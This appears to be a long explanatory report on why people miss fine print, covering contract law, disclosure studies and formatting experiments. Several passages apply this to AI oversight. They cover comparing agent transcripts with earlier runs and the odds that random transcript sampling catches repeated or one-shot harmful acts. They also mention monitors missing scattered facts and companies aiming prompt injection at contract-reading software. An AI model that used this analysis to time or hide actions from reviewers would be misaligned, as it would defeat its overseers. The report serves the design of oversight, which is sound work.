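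Schwartz and Wilde assumed that most markets contain a significant number of informed buyers. Bakos and colleagues point out that the evidence Schwartz and Wilde cited was about interest rates. Before a federal disclosure law, about 14% of families could accurately estimate the rate on their loans. An interest rate is a price, and people give more attention to prices than to other terms.

Readers must also refuse bad terms, and there is little sign that they do. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that people who read a software licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. In the 2007 records, 6 of the 49 shoppers who opened a licence (12%) went on to start paying, compared with 9% of those who had not opened one. The numbers are too small to show that reading encourages people to buy, but there is no sign in them that it puts people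 off.

Marotta-Wurgler returned to the argument in 2026, in the *Introduction* she wrote with Markovits and Scott to a volume honouring Schwartz. She had not found the informed minority in the markets she studied, she wrote, but she still values the theory as a way to think about markets case by case.

None of this proves that licences are unfair, because a seller may also worry about its reputation or about lawsuits. In *Focusing on the Fine Print*, an NYU Law interview, Marotta-Wurgler described a comparison of more than 500 software contracts. Those that buyers could see only after paying were no worse than those available beforehand. If readers had been restraining sellers, the contracts that nobody could read before paying should have been worse, so something else was probably restraining them.

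### The chance that someone notices

A harmful clause might still come to light if just one buyer finds it. Suppose 0.2% of buyers open the licence and 500 people buy the product. The chance that none of them opens it is 0.998 to the power of 500, or about 37%. But whoever does open it must also notice the clause and do something about it:

*chance that nobody acts = (1 − share who open it × share of those who notice × share of those who act)^(number of buyers)*

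If half of those who open the licence notice the clause, and a fifth of those who notice it act, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 90%. With 50,000 buyers, that chance would be less than one in 10,000. A large company can therefore expect someone to object eventually, while a small one may go unchallenged for years.

*The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (Ayres and Schwartz, 2014) describes a licence in which the software company PC Pitstop offered a reward to users who read the section containing the offer and got in touch. Four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000. By contrast, within days of launching its Chrome browser, Google promised to change the licence after a public controversy. The licence had given the company sweeping rights over whatever users sent through the browser.

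The Chrome case depended on publicity rather than on an informed minority. One reader who publishes a bad clause can warn everyone else, but only because all the buyers have the same contract. A buyer who quietly leaves costs the seller one sale, so it takes many such buyers to change a contract.

### Terms that are worse than buyers expect

Ayres and Schwartz gave up on getting people to read the terms. They think most unread terms do no harm because buyers already have a fair idea of them. New-car buyers know that the warranty will run out, though they have probably not read it. But borrowers may not know that their mortgage charges a penalty for early repayment. Ayres and Schwartz call it "term optimism" when buyers expect better terms than they get, and they argue that the law should concentrate on these cases.

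They propose that large sellers regularly survey customers on what they think the contract contains. A term at least as good as the median customer expects would be enforceable even if it was buried in the text. A worse term would be enforceable only if the seller put it in a warning box with a standard border, where the most important terms would have to come first. Sellers could not fill the box with terms that customers already expected, since a long box would go unread too. In a trial survey about Facebook's terms, users judged many provisions correctly but were too optimistic about a few.

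Under the proposal, a reviewer should look for clauses that depart from what the other party reasonably expects, because such a departure can make a clause harmful even if its wording is ordinary. The same is true of an AI agent's actions, since a command to delete files is routine in one task and alarming in another.

Language models could also read contracts on a buyer's behalf. Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses* reprints an abstract by Arbel and Becher, who report that models shortened contracts by 49% and made them easier to read. A buyer would then depend on the model to keep the few unexpected terms in the shortened version.

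### Blame for unread terms

Buyers who miss a bad term when they sign often discover it later, when it costs them money. Their complaints would reveal what nobody had noticed at first, but experiments suggest that many would not complain.

*A Psychological Account of Consent to Fine Print* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) reports five studies in which people judged short stories about consumers and contracts. Participants doubted whether a buyer had really agreed to the fine print, and they recognised that nobody can be expected to read everything. When the story included a loss caused by an unread term, these doubts disappeared. Participants then held that the buyer had clearly consented and deserved the blame, however long the contract was.

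Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, examined a more extreme case, in which the seller lies about the product and the contract contradicts the lie. Across four studies, people without legal training, unlike those with it, tended to think such a contract was binding. Whether the seller had lied made little difference to their answers. When the contract contained the contradicting clause, participants were less willing to sue, complain to management or even post a bad review. Telling them about laws against deception weakened their belief that the contract was final but did not remove it.

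Participants in both sets of experiments judged invented cases, and people who have actually lost money may be angrier. Still, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers describe a fraud that lasted more than two decades. The marketing company Vertrue sold club memberships by telephone with a supposedly free or risk-free trial, then charged customers who did not cancel in time, as the fine print allowed. A court finally ordered Vertrue to repay nearly $30 million to over 500,000 people, or about $60 each.

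Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how much harmful text people have missed. Fine print helps its author because customers don't read it and because they blame themselves when they finally do.

### Investors who had the text

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) found that investors, too, missed important information in public company reports. Investors have far more at stake in an annual report than consumers have in the licence for a $64 program, and many of them read such reports for a living.

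American public companies must file an annual report and three quarterly ones each year. By 2014, annual reports were about six times as long as in 1995. Cohen and colleagues collected the filings from 1995 to 2014 and compared each report with the one for the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. The next table uses three of these measures to compare the sentence "We expect demand to increase" with new versions of it. The first two new versions are Cohen and colleagues' own examples.

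| Measure | "We expect worldwide demand to increase" | "We expect weakness in sales" | "We expect demand to decrease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, based on how often each word occurs | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Jaccard similarity, the shared words as a fraction of all the different words | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Edit distance, the number of words to delete or add | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The fourth measure counts the words that a program such as Microsoft Word marks as changed and adjusts for the length of the two reports. None of the four depends on meaning, so the last sentence scores as fairly similar to the original although it means the opposite. An investor can use them to see that a report has changed a lot, but someone still has to work out whether the change matters.

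Each month, Cohen and colleagues sorted companies into five equal groups by how much their latest report had changed. They calculated the profit from buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most. After adjustment for the usual measures of risk, and with larger companies given more weight, this strategy earned between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. When the companies were sorted only by changes in the section on risk factors, the profit reached 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year. They treat their results for individual sections as suggestive, because these results vary with the method.

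About 86% of large changes were negative in tone, and they predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. Yet share prices hardly moved in the ten days before and after a report came out. They fell over the following six months, as the bad news emerged in other ways, and did not recover.

Baxter, a maker of medical equipment, is their main example. In its report for 2009, published on 23 February 2010, Baxter mentioned its Colleague infusion pump nearly three times as often as in the previous report. It had earlier warned of possible "additional charges" connected with the pump, and now warned of "substantial additional charges". The share price did not react. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and that Baxter had to recall the Colleague. Baxter's shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

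An investor who read only the new report would have seen a routine cautious sentence. They would have needed the older sentence to recognise it as a warning. Companies print last year's figures next to this year's in their financial tables but don't do the same for the text, so readers have to compare the wording themselves.

Cohen and colleagues found some evidence that readers who compare a report with the previous year's notice more. Using download records from the regulator's website, they identified reports for which many users had also downloaded the previous year's version. Share prices reacted sooner to changes in those reports, and the later losses were smaller, though the second result was statistically significant for only two of the four measures. The delayed losses were also concentrated among companies whose text made no explicit comparison with the previous year.

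Inattention is a good explanation for these results, but there are others. Some investors may have seen the changes and misjudged their importance. People who download two reports may also be better informed in other ways. The data end in 2014, long before language models could compare two filings in minutes, so the trading profits may well be smaller now. Still, the study is strong evidence that prices can fail to reflect a text that thousands of well-paid professionals are free to read.

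Reviewers of AI transcripts could use the same method by comparing a run with earlier runs of the same task. This would draw attention to an unusual action even if its wording was not alarming. It would work best for repetitive jobs, because an agent may solve an open-ended task differently every time for harmless reasons. The comparison would also miss a harmful action that was already there in the earlier runs.

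### What checking a sample can deter

Developers who can't review every transcript may check only a sample. A random sample has one advantage over relying on buyers to read contracts, because an author cannot know which texts will escape review. Buyers choose what to read, and Bakos and colleagues found that they opened the licences of large companies less often than those of small ones.

But one careful reader can check a licence for every buyer, because they all get the same text. Transcripts differ, so a clean one is little evidence that a rare harmful act is absent from the rest. What a sample can do is make repeated misconduct risky:

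*chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − share checked × recall)^(number of harmful acts)*

Suppose reviewers check 5% of transcripts at random and recognise 60% of the harmful acts in them. Each act then has a 3% chance of being detected. If each act is in a separate transcript and the chances are independent, an author who acts ten times has a 26% chance of being caught at least once, and one who acts a hundred times has a 95% chance.

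Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty. If the author keeps the gain from an act even when caught, the penalty must be more than 33 times that gain to make a 3% risk unattractive. A company can face such a penalty because it has money, a reputation and future sales to lose. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is that its developers restrict or retrain it. That can deter an agent only if it considers the consequences and wants to avoid them. Developers can increase the risk of being caught by searching all of a model's other runs once they detect one such act.

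Sampling offers little protection against an author who needs to succeed only once and whose act cannot be undone, such as leaking a secret or destroying the only copy of a file. In the same example, that author escapes detection 97% of the time, and would still escape 70% of the time if reviewers checked half of all transcripts. Even when reviewers detect the act, they do so after the damage is done, and a penalty does not deter an author who already has everything it wanted. To prevent such an act, someone has to check it before it takes effect.

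## When contract law says a term should have been noticed

Contract law deals with most unread terms only after they have cost someone money, when a customer sues and the company relies on a clause the customer never saw. To decide whether the clause is binding, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable person ought to have noticed it, whereas a monitor's recall measures what the monitor actually found.

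### The duty to read and its exceptions

Anyone who signs a contract is normally bound by all of it, including the parts they didn't read. Lawyers call this the duty to read, although there is no separate penalty for not reading. The rule lets each side rely on the other's signature. Without it, people could get out of a bad bargain by saying they had never looked at the terms.

*Specht v. Netscape Communications Corporation* (2002), a ruling about free software by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes an exception under California law for terms in a document that does not look like a contract. Such a term does not bind someone if nobody drew their attention to it. The older cases it cites concern paper documents. In 1967 a California court enforced the terms printed on an airport parking ticket, because an ordinarily prudent driver would have been alert to them. In 1979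 another California court refused to enforce a bank's service charge on money orders, because buyers could not see the charge until after the purchase.

Courts also treat people as knowing whatever they would have learned by following up an obvious clue. Under this rule, called inquiry notice, a term can bind a customer who noticed nothing if a prudent customer would have looked.

### Three definitions of "conspicuous"

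The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial dealings that each state enacts in its own version, requires certain terms to be conspicuous, such as a disclaimer of the implied warranty of merchantability, a seller's unstated promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. Mercedes Tunstall, a lawyer, writes in The Banking Law Journal (2025) that if such a term is not conspicuous, a court can cancel it or even the whole contract.

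*Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts and the "Totality of the Circumstances"* (Weise, 2025) compares the three ways the Code has defined the word.

| Version | General test | Formats listed as conspicuous |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | A reasonable person ought to have noticed the term | A printed heading in capitals; body text in larger or contrasting type or colour; any term in a telegram |
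| 2001 | The same | A heading in capitals at least as large as the text around it, or in contrasting type, font or colour; body text that is larger, contrasting or set off by symbols |
| 2022 | The same, "based on the totality of the circumstances" | None |

Weise calls the lists safe harbours, because a contract drafter who used a listed format could expect the term to count. They were never completely safe, because the drafters of the 2001 version told courts in the official comment not to use the list to reach a result that conflicted with the general test.

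The committee that wrote the 2022 version, which included Weise, dropped the lists because contracts now reach people through pop-up windows, expanding text and vibrations, and because how a term looks on a screen depends partly on the device. The committee moved the old formats into a much longer official comment, as factors for a court to weigh. Bold capitals, for example, may not make a term conspicuous if the surrounding terms are in bold capitals too. A disclaimer of warranties under the heading "Warranty" may not be conspicuous either, because the heading is misleading.

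Position is another factor. According to the comment, a term at the beginning of a record, or near the place where the customer agrees, is more likely to be conspicuous than one in the middle of a long record, unless the drafter draws attention to it. The comment's drafters thus assumed that a term's position affects whether people notice it.

Tunstall reported in early 2025 that 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the 2022 amendments. The new definition took effect in New York on 3 June 2026, in the *General Definitions* section of the state's code. New York's previous definition had no list of formats, so the change only adds the phrase about the totality of the circumstances. Tunstall advises companies to stop assuming that large blocks of capitals are enough, even in contracts between businesses. Experiments on readers suggest that capitals never helped much.

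### Where the notice stood on the screen

The Code's definition covers only terms that the Code requires to be conspicuous. A website's terms of use come under ordinary state contract law, but judges ask a similar question about them. Most of the leading cases concern arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and often stop customers from suing as a group. To enforce such a clause, the company must show that the customer agreed to the terms containing it.

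Courts distinguish several ways of agreeing online. With clickwrap, the user must tick a box or click a button marked "I agree", and courts routinely enforce the terms. With browsewrap, the terms are behind a link and the company treats continued use of the site as agreement, which courts seldom accept. Sign-in wrap falls in between. The user clicks a button to do something else, such as create an account, and a notice near the button says that clicking it also means accepting the linked terms.

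In *Specht*, Netscape invited people to download a free program called SmartDownload. Visitors saw praise for the program and, at the bottom of the screen, a download button. The only mention of a licence was below the button, where they could see it only by scrolling, and reaching the licence itself took two more clicks. The Second Circuit refused to enforce the licence, because people who are urged to download a free program immediately have no particular reason to look further down the page. Netscape argued that some monitors showed the mention of the licence on the first screen. The judges declined to order a trial on this, partly because Netscape's lawyers had earlier insisted that the facts were not in dispute.

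The notice was much better placed in the Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A marketing company offered gift cards and free samples to people who entered their contact details. The notice was between the required boxes and a large green "continue" button, and on one of the two pages it was directly above the button. But it was in tiny grey print, smaller than everything around it, which the judges found barely legible, and its links were the same grey. The wording also failed, because the notice stated that users understood and agreed to the terms, but nothing told them that clicking the button meant agreeing.

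The court required a reasonably conspicuous notice and an action that unambiguously shows agreement. It put the burden on website owners because they have complete control over their sites' design.

The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025) applied this test to a company that sells access to gyms and fitness classes. Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription and later sued over renewal charges. She had gone through three screens that each had a notice in small grey print with blue links.

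| | Where the notice stood | What meant agreement, according to the notice | Button | The majority's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 1 | Below two buttons, one for email users and one for Facebook users | Clicking either button | Continue | An email user would probably click the first button and read no further |
| Screen 2 | Directly above the button | "Signing up" | Continue | No button was marked "sign up", so the user had to guess which action counted |
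| Screen 3 | Directly above the button, after a question about gift cards | Nothing specific | Redeem now | The user might think that the button redeemed a gift card |

The judges held, two to one, that Chabolla had not agreed to the terms, even though two of the notices were right where she had to click. The arbitration clause itself was in capitals in the second paragraph of the terms, where anyone who opened them would quickly have found it.

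Judge Bybee, dissenting, thought any one of the screens was enough, because the notices were centimetres from the buttons and a customer who has typed in her name and card number knows she is signing up for something. Less than two months later, in *Godun v. JustAnswer*, the same court refused to enforce another company's sign-in wrap. According to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements*, one of the judges wrote separately to urge the court to find a "more sensical approach".

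In April 2026 a California judge did enforce ClassPass's terms, against a different customer. The law professor Goldman (2026) compares the two cases in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation*. The second customer had joined through Facebook, on a screen with the bold heading "Sign up". But the notice there referred to signing up with Facebook, while the button used the word "continue". A similar mismatch had counted against ClassPass the year before. The notice on a later screen mentioned "the" button although there were two, and the judge took "the" to mean "either".

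The Eleventh Circuit also split in *Tejon v. Zeus Networks, LLC* (2026), which concerned a video service's subscription page. The page had two large red buttons with a grey, underlined link to the terms beneath them. The majority found the link among the smallest and least visible text on the page. The dissenting judge found it central, in clear contrast to the black background and as large as most of the other text. The majority added that no single design feature is required, and that the company could have mentioned arbitration in the notice. The notice in *Berman* did mention arbitration, but this made no difference because users were unlikely to see the notice.

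*Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026), by the law firm Proskauer, covers two more decisions. In *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, the Sixth Circuit enforced terms linked in blue directly below the buttons on a mortgage information site. It called the question "close", and the lower court had decided it the other way. The judges gave some weight to the kind of transaction, since someone looking for a mortgage has more reason to expect terms than someone making a single purchase. In *Hoover v. Cleo AI*, the court held two customers to terms they had accepted by clicking "I agree" in 2025, but let a third go on suing because that customer had seen only a vaguer screen from 2019.

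Proskauer argues that these rulings do not necessarily conflict, because the screens and the state laws differed. That may be right, but it does not explain why judges in each of *Chabolla*, *Tejon* and *Dahdah* disagreed about the same screen.

### Facts that a company prints but buries

American securities law has a similar rule for what companies tell investors. Under the buried-facts doctrine, a court can treat a fact as undisclosed if the company printed it in a way that conceals or obscures it. In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, said this can happen when the fact is hidden in a very long document, or when the company scatters pieces of it so that a reasonable shareholder does not see how they fit together.

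A company that hides a contract term usually loses only the right to enforce it, but it may have to compensate investors if it misleads them by burying an important fact. The rule against burying facts probably would not have helped Baxter's shareholders, because the company's new warning was legible and all in one place.

A monitor, too, can read every step in an agent's transcript and still fail to connect facts scattered across it. A test with one harmful passage in one place would not reveal this failure.

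### Fixed formats or results

Weise distinguishes three kinds of legal test. Under a bright-line rule, the drafter must meet stated conditions, such as a minimum type size. A safe harbour lets the drafter either meet such conditions or persuade a court that the result was good enough. Under a totality-of-the-circumstances test, the court considers only the result.

Rules that require a fixed format are predictable and easy to apply. A drafter knows before printing that a heading in capitals will be enough, and a judge can confirm it at a glance. But a company can comply and readers can still miss the term, because the rule covers only formatting.

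Weise prefers to judge results because companies present terms in too many ways for any list to cover, new technology adds more, and an author can manipulate a fixed rule to defeat its purpose. Weise accepts that judging results takes more of the courts' time and makes outcomes harder to predict. Weise served on the 2022 drafting committee and is defending its choice, but the argument also includes an example that supports the opposite view.

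When a lender takes property as security for a loan, it files a public notice under the borrower's name. The Uniform Commercial Code used to accept minor errors in the name if they were not seriously misleading. This made searches of the register inefficient for other lenders, so since the 1999 amendments the notice must give a registered company's name exactly as it appears in the public record. An exact rule works well for names because the filer can copy the name and the searcher knows what to look for. It would work less well for deciding whether a customer should have noticed a term, because nobody can list in advance everything on a screen that might draw the customer's eye away from it.

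The main objection to judging results is that judges are guessing. Goldman compares the case law to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go, and points out that the judge in the second ClassPass case cited no evidence about what consumers think. Bybee warned that tiny differences between websites would produce opposite rulings. If so, neither a company designing a notice nor a customer considering a lawsuit can predict whether a court will find the notice good enough.

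A company could reduce the guesswork by showing its screen to a sample of typical customers and counting how many notice the term. Someone would still have to decide what share is enough, because the Code gives no number. If 60% notice it, a judge could reasonably emphasize either that most customers saw the term or that 40% missed it.

Uncertainty also leads companies to return to a fixed format. Bybee predicted that they would adopt clickwrap or make users scroll through the terms, because courts reliably enforce both, and Goldman recommends clickwrap for the same reason. Under the 2022 comment, likewise, separate agreement to a term is generally enough to make it conspicuous. But clicking "I agree" shows only that customers know there are terms, and nearly all of Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's participants missed clauses that were on the screen.

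The penalty for failing the test can be mild. If one in 100 affected customers sues and half of those win, the company still has the benefit of the term against the other 99.5%. Arbitration clauses are an exception, because a customer who defeats one may be able to sue on behalf of everyone affected, as Chabolla was trying to do. Government agencies can also act without a customer complaint. Tunstall explains that federal consumer-protection law requires many disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous", a stricter standard than the Code's, and that federal agencies and state attorneys general can treat a failure to meet it as a deceptive practice.

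### Unfair terms that customers could see

The *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law influence courts but do not bind them. It adds a second layer of protection. Under the first, a standard term becomes part of the contract only if the customer agrees to the transaction after reasonable notice of the term and a reasonable chance to review it.

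In the official comment that Weise quotes, the Restatement's drafters acknowledge that consumers rarely give informed consent to standard terms, and that elaborate procedures for obtaining it would bring little benefit and might add costs. They conclude that if customers are not expected to examine the terms beforehand, courts should examine them afterwards. A court can strike down a term that is extremely one-sided or that takes away what the customer thought they were paying for, even if the company displayed it clearly.

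The legal ground is unconscionability, which concerns both how a term came into the contract and how unfair it is. Under the Restatement, the first part depends on whether a reasonable consumer would have been unaware of the term, or would not have understood its implications, and so would not have taken it into account. Hardly anyone opens a licence, so a great many terms would fit that description. In practice, much therefore depends on how unfair the term is.

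Under other sections of the Restatement, courts should interpret unclear terms in line with consumers' reasonable expectations and enforce promises a seller made before the contract. The second rule would help buyers like those in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's studies, who believed fine print could cancel what the seller had told them.

This second layer makes hiding a term less worthwhile, because an author who gets an unfair term past every reader may still be unable to enforce it. Limits on what an AI agent is permitted to do work similarly, since they apply however the agent describes its actions. But a court can strike down a term only if someone brings a case. If the contract contains a valid arbitration clause, an arbitrator will often decide whether the other terms are fair, so a company that wins the argument about notice may also keep the fairness dispute out of court.

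### Software that reads contracts for consumers

Arbel and Becher, the legal scholars who tested how well language models shorten contracts, call software that reads and evaluates contracts for consumers "smart readers". Such software could explain a clause in plain language or warn that it is unusual. It could also revive the informed-minority argument. Too few buyers read carefully for that argument to hold when reading a licence takes ten minutes, but there might be enough if software did it in seconds and buyers acted on the warnings.

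Companies could respond by writing their terms with the software in mind. A company can run its terms through the same smart reader its customers use and see what the summary leaves out, while a customer may see only the summary. A company could also try prompt injection, though its own form would then be evidence against it.

Popular contract-reading software would also make buyers' mistakes less independent. If all buyers rely on the same program, it may miss a bad clause for all of them, and then even a large number of buyers offers little protection.

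Smart readers could also change the legal test. If most people used one, a court might decide that a reasonable customer ought to have noticed anything the software would have found. Customers without the software would then face a much stricter duty to read. But the 2022 comment could help customers, because its drafters told courts to consider the equipment and settings that typical customers are likely to use. They were writing about how terms appear on different devices, but if a court extended the idea to smart readers, a term that the usual software misses might not be conspicuous, even if a person could easily read it on the screen.

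## Experiments on making a term noticeable

Judges deciding whether a customer should have noticed a term seldom have evidence about what customers do notice. Experimenters have gathered some by showing people the same clause in different formats and then asking them about it. Their results go against contract drafters' old habit of printing important clauses in capitals.

A reader can notice a clause without understanding it, or understand it without doing anything differently. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a model of safety warnings that keeps these steps apart. People must pay attention to a warning, understand it, believe it and have a motive to obey before their behaviour changes. A simplified version is a product:

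*share who act = share who notice × share of those who understand × share of those who then act*

If 80% of people notice a warning, half of those understand it, and a quarter of those who understand it change what they do, then 10% of people act on the warning. If everyone noticed it, that figure would rise only to 12.5%.

### Capital letters

In *ALL-CAPS*, Arbel and Toler (2020) ran the first experiments on whether capitals help. They also collected the standard contracts of 500 large companies, including Amazon and Uber, and used a program to count the capitals. Nancy Kim, who reviewed a draft of the paper for the legal scholarship review site Jotwell, reports that about 77% of the contracts had at least one paragraph entirely in capitals. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, 9% of all the words were in capitals.

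About 570 people, according to the summary, read contract terms that included the cancellation policy for a free trial. Some saw the policy in capitals and others saw it in ordinary print, and then they answered questions about it. Capitals did not improve their recall. Among people over 55, 60% of those who saw capitals answered wrongly, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary print.

The result for older readers is less certain than the gap suggests, because only some of the participants were older. In their January 2020 draft, Arbel and Toler called capitals "significantly harmful to older readers". In the version published that December, they reported only "some evidence" of harm.

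Capitals may be harder to read because their shapes are more alike. In a separate study, people rated contracts with capitals 22% harder to read and 13% harder to understand. Capitals did not help readers under time pressure either, though those readers should benefit most from a format that draws the eye.

Arbel and Toler also tested a liability disclaimer in ordinary print, in capitals, in a box and in bold. On one question, 27% of those who saw bold answered wrongly, compared with 48 to 57% for the other formats. The test was exploratory, and they do not propose bold as the new standard, because readers stop noticing any format that appears everywhere. They would rather make certain key terms unenforceable unless the company proves that those terms were conspicuous. Companies know how to make text noticeable, and Arbel and Toler point out that company advertisements almost never contain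 blocks of capitals.

### A gift card with one coloured clause

A recall question can't show whether someone who answers wrongly overlooked the clause, misunderstood it or forgot it. In *Color Helps Consumers Notice and Understand Contract Terms*, Romano, Rose and Sotis (2026) used several kinds of question to separate these outcomes. In three experiments with 6,500 people, they found that colour helped people recognise a clause, understand it without prompting and find information in it, but that capitals were ineffective.

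An earlier version, *Colors Can Help Consumers Understand Contracts* (2024), describes the first two experiments in detail. Participants entered a lottery and chose between $20 in cash and a $25 gift card as their prize. The real terms of an Amazon gift card appeared below the choice, without the company's name. Only the format of the limitation of liability section varied. The first experiment randomly assigned 4,000 people to one of four formats. The table shows the share of correct answers reported in the 2024 version.

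| Question | Ordinary print | Capitals | Yellow highlight | Yellow highlight and capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many sections stood out? | 30% | 26% | 86% | 85% |
| Was there a section called "Limitation of liability"? | 62% | 61% | 67% | 66% |
| What can you do if the card doesn't work? (marked section) | 25% | 24% | 34% | 33% |
| When does the card expire? (unmarked section) | 54% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
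| Find a fact in the marked section | 76% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| Find a fact in an unmarked section | 78% | 83% | 80% | 78% |

Participants had to give short answers, in their own words, to the two questions about the card's failure and expiry. Two law students marked the answers independently, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The terms appeared on the screen again for the last two questions.

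Nearly everyone in the yellow groups noticed that one section was highlighted, but only about a third could say what it meant for a card that didn't work. The colour raised understanding by 9 percentage points over ordinary print, a substantial gain but far smaller than its effect on noticing.

Capitals didn't fail entirely. People who saw them were better at finding a fact in the marked section than people who saw ordinary print. But they were also better at finding one in an unmarked section, so the capitals may not have directed them to the clause. They spent about 47 seconds longer on the whole survey and may have read more of the terms. The slightly lower score for capitals in the first row doesn't show that capitals made the section less noticeable, because the correct number was one for people who saw capitals and zero for people who saw ordinary print.

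In the second experiment, 1,600 other people saw the section in red, blue, green or a darker yellow. Between 39% and 47% of people knew what to do about a faulty card, depending on the color, and red did best. The darker yellow did at least as well as the bright yellow of the first experiment, although it contrasted much less with black text. Comparisons between the two experiments are weaker than those within the first because the two groups joined separately.

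The published article concludes that colour did not reduce understanding of the other clauses, but the results in the earlier version are more mixed. There, 47% of the red group and 48% of the green group knew when the card expired, compared with 56% of the capitals group. People who saw ordinary letters highlighted in yellow found the fact in the marked section about 11 seconds faster than people who saw no highlight, but took about 14 seconds longer to find the one in an unmarked section. Romano and colleagues suggest that these readers checked the yellow section first.

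The experiment also tested colour under favourable conditions. The terms were on the page rather than behind a link, and participants were all told to read them carefully. Colour inside a software licence can help at most the one or two shoppers in 1,000 who open it.

### Why one mark works better than many

People remember an item better when it differs from its surroundings. Psychologists call this the isolation effect, and Hedwig von Restorff described it in 1933. If nine words in a list are black and one is red, people are more likely to remember the red one. A black word in a red list would have the same advantage, because the effect comes from the contrast rather than from the color red.

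The isolation effect could explain why yellow worked and capitals did not. In a program that predicts where people will look on an image, the yellow section scored as more eye-catching than the same section in ordinary print, but capitals made little difference. Romano and colleagues later used webcams to track the eyes of 320 people, and the results suggest that colour makes the clause stand out without making people read for longer. This fits the isolation effect but doesn't prove that it caused the better answers.

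Colour helped less when several clauses were coloured. One would expect this from the isolation effect, because each coloured clause then resembles the others and no longer stands out. Arbel and Toler explain the failure of overused formats differently. They think people become accustomed to a format over time, which could happen even if each contract contained only one marked clause.

Colour might also have worked because coloured contract terms are still a novelty. Romano and colleagues reply that the isolation effect does not depend on novelty, and that colour still works in advertising after decades of use. But they accept that people will learn to ignore highlighted terms if the terms are usually irrelevant to them. A one-off experiment cannot show how quickly that would happen.

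A company could also comply with a rule requiring colour by highlighting nearly everything. To prevent this, the 2024 version proposes that the important clause must reach a minimum score from a program that predicts where people look. Colouring the whole contract would lower that clause's score, so it would not satisfy the rule. The proposal depends on further studies confirming that a higher score goes with better understanding. A program could check the score before publication, which would make the rule more predictable than one that relies on a judge's impression of a screen.

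### Where a warning stands

Experiments that varied the location of product warnings have produced conflicting results. In studies from 1985 and 1987, Wogalter and colleagues found that a warning should come before the instructions. Frantz and colleagues concluded in the 1990s that it should be among them. In a 2002 review, Wogalter and colleagues called the evidence on this point "equivocal".

How people read labels may explain part of the disagreement. Frantz tested four labels each for a mock drain cleaner and a mock wood sealant, varying where the safety information appeared, how explicit it was and whether it was in a paragraph or a numbered list. In The University Record's *Product warning labels*, Frantz says that people scanned for the part that helped them do the job and filtered out the rest. People who read from the top will reach an opening warning first, but those who go straight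 to the directions may never see it. They could hardly miss a warning between two steps they have to follow.

The same location can therefore be good for one reader and poor for another. The review found more consistently that warnings work best close to the hazard in space and time. In one study, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were using. People took longer to find a warning when there was clutter around it.

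YouGov, a polling company, found a similar advantage for text that people had to use. In a survey about bans, respondents seemed to miss the word "ban" in the question above a grid of items, even when it was bold and underlined. When YouGov moved the word into the items themselves, the answers followed the expected political pattern. This is less direct evidence than eye tracking, because YouGov inferred from people's answers whether they had noticed the word.

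### Simpler notices that people still skip

Changing the format or position of a clause may have little effect on people who have decided not to read it. In 2016, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested privacy notices on people who believed they were taking a survey about risky sexual behaviour, a subject on which privacy should matter. Some notices followed recommended practice, with clear headings and legible type. One was a short warning label of the kind Ayres and Schwartz had proposed for unexpected contract terms.

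Romano and colleagues report that the recommended practices made almost no difference to how many questions people answered correctly, and that the warning label helped only slightly. Nearly everyone clicked through without taking time to read, whatever the format.

Romano and colleagues object that the test measured recognition rather than understanding. In four of the five multiple-choice questions, the correct option repeated or closely followed the notice's wording. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the simplified notices worked. Familiar wording should have made the questions easier for anyone who had read the notice, so the lack of improvement suggests that most people had not read it.

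The gift-card experiment got a better result partly because its participants were told to read the terms. The two findings are compatible, since a coloured clause or a clear heading can only help people who look at the page instead of clicking past it.

### Noticing a term and acting on it

In the gift-card experiments, better understanding hardly changed what people chose. The share who took the gift card instead of cash did not differ clearly between formats, apart from a borderline shift towards cash in the green group. Romano and colleagues reasonably suggest that the liability clause may not have been important enough to affect the choice. The result does not show that people would ignore a clause that could cost them a lot of money.

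Research on credit cards found the same gap for a term that does cost money. American rules require card issuers to print the interest rate in large type. *Does the visual salience of credit card features affect choice* (2022) cites interviews in which large type helped people identify the rate, but laboratory tests in which it had little or no effect on which card participants chose. Industry representatives object that emphasising the rate makes other important features less noticeable, much as the coloured clause slowed people's search through the rest of the gift-card terms.

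Even a format that changes choices may not help everyone. In experiments they describe on Oxford Law Blogs, Kricheli-Katz and Marotta-Wurgler had more than 3,500 people choose among three $100 gift cards with different fees and waiting times. The formats ranged from hiding the terms to displaying them in full. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the study suggests that disclosures can help some groups choose better but lead others, particularly financially vulnerable people, to choices that harm them.

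### Marks for an AI monitor

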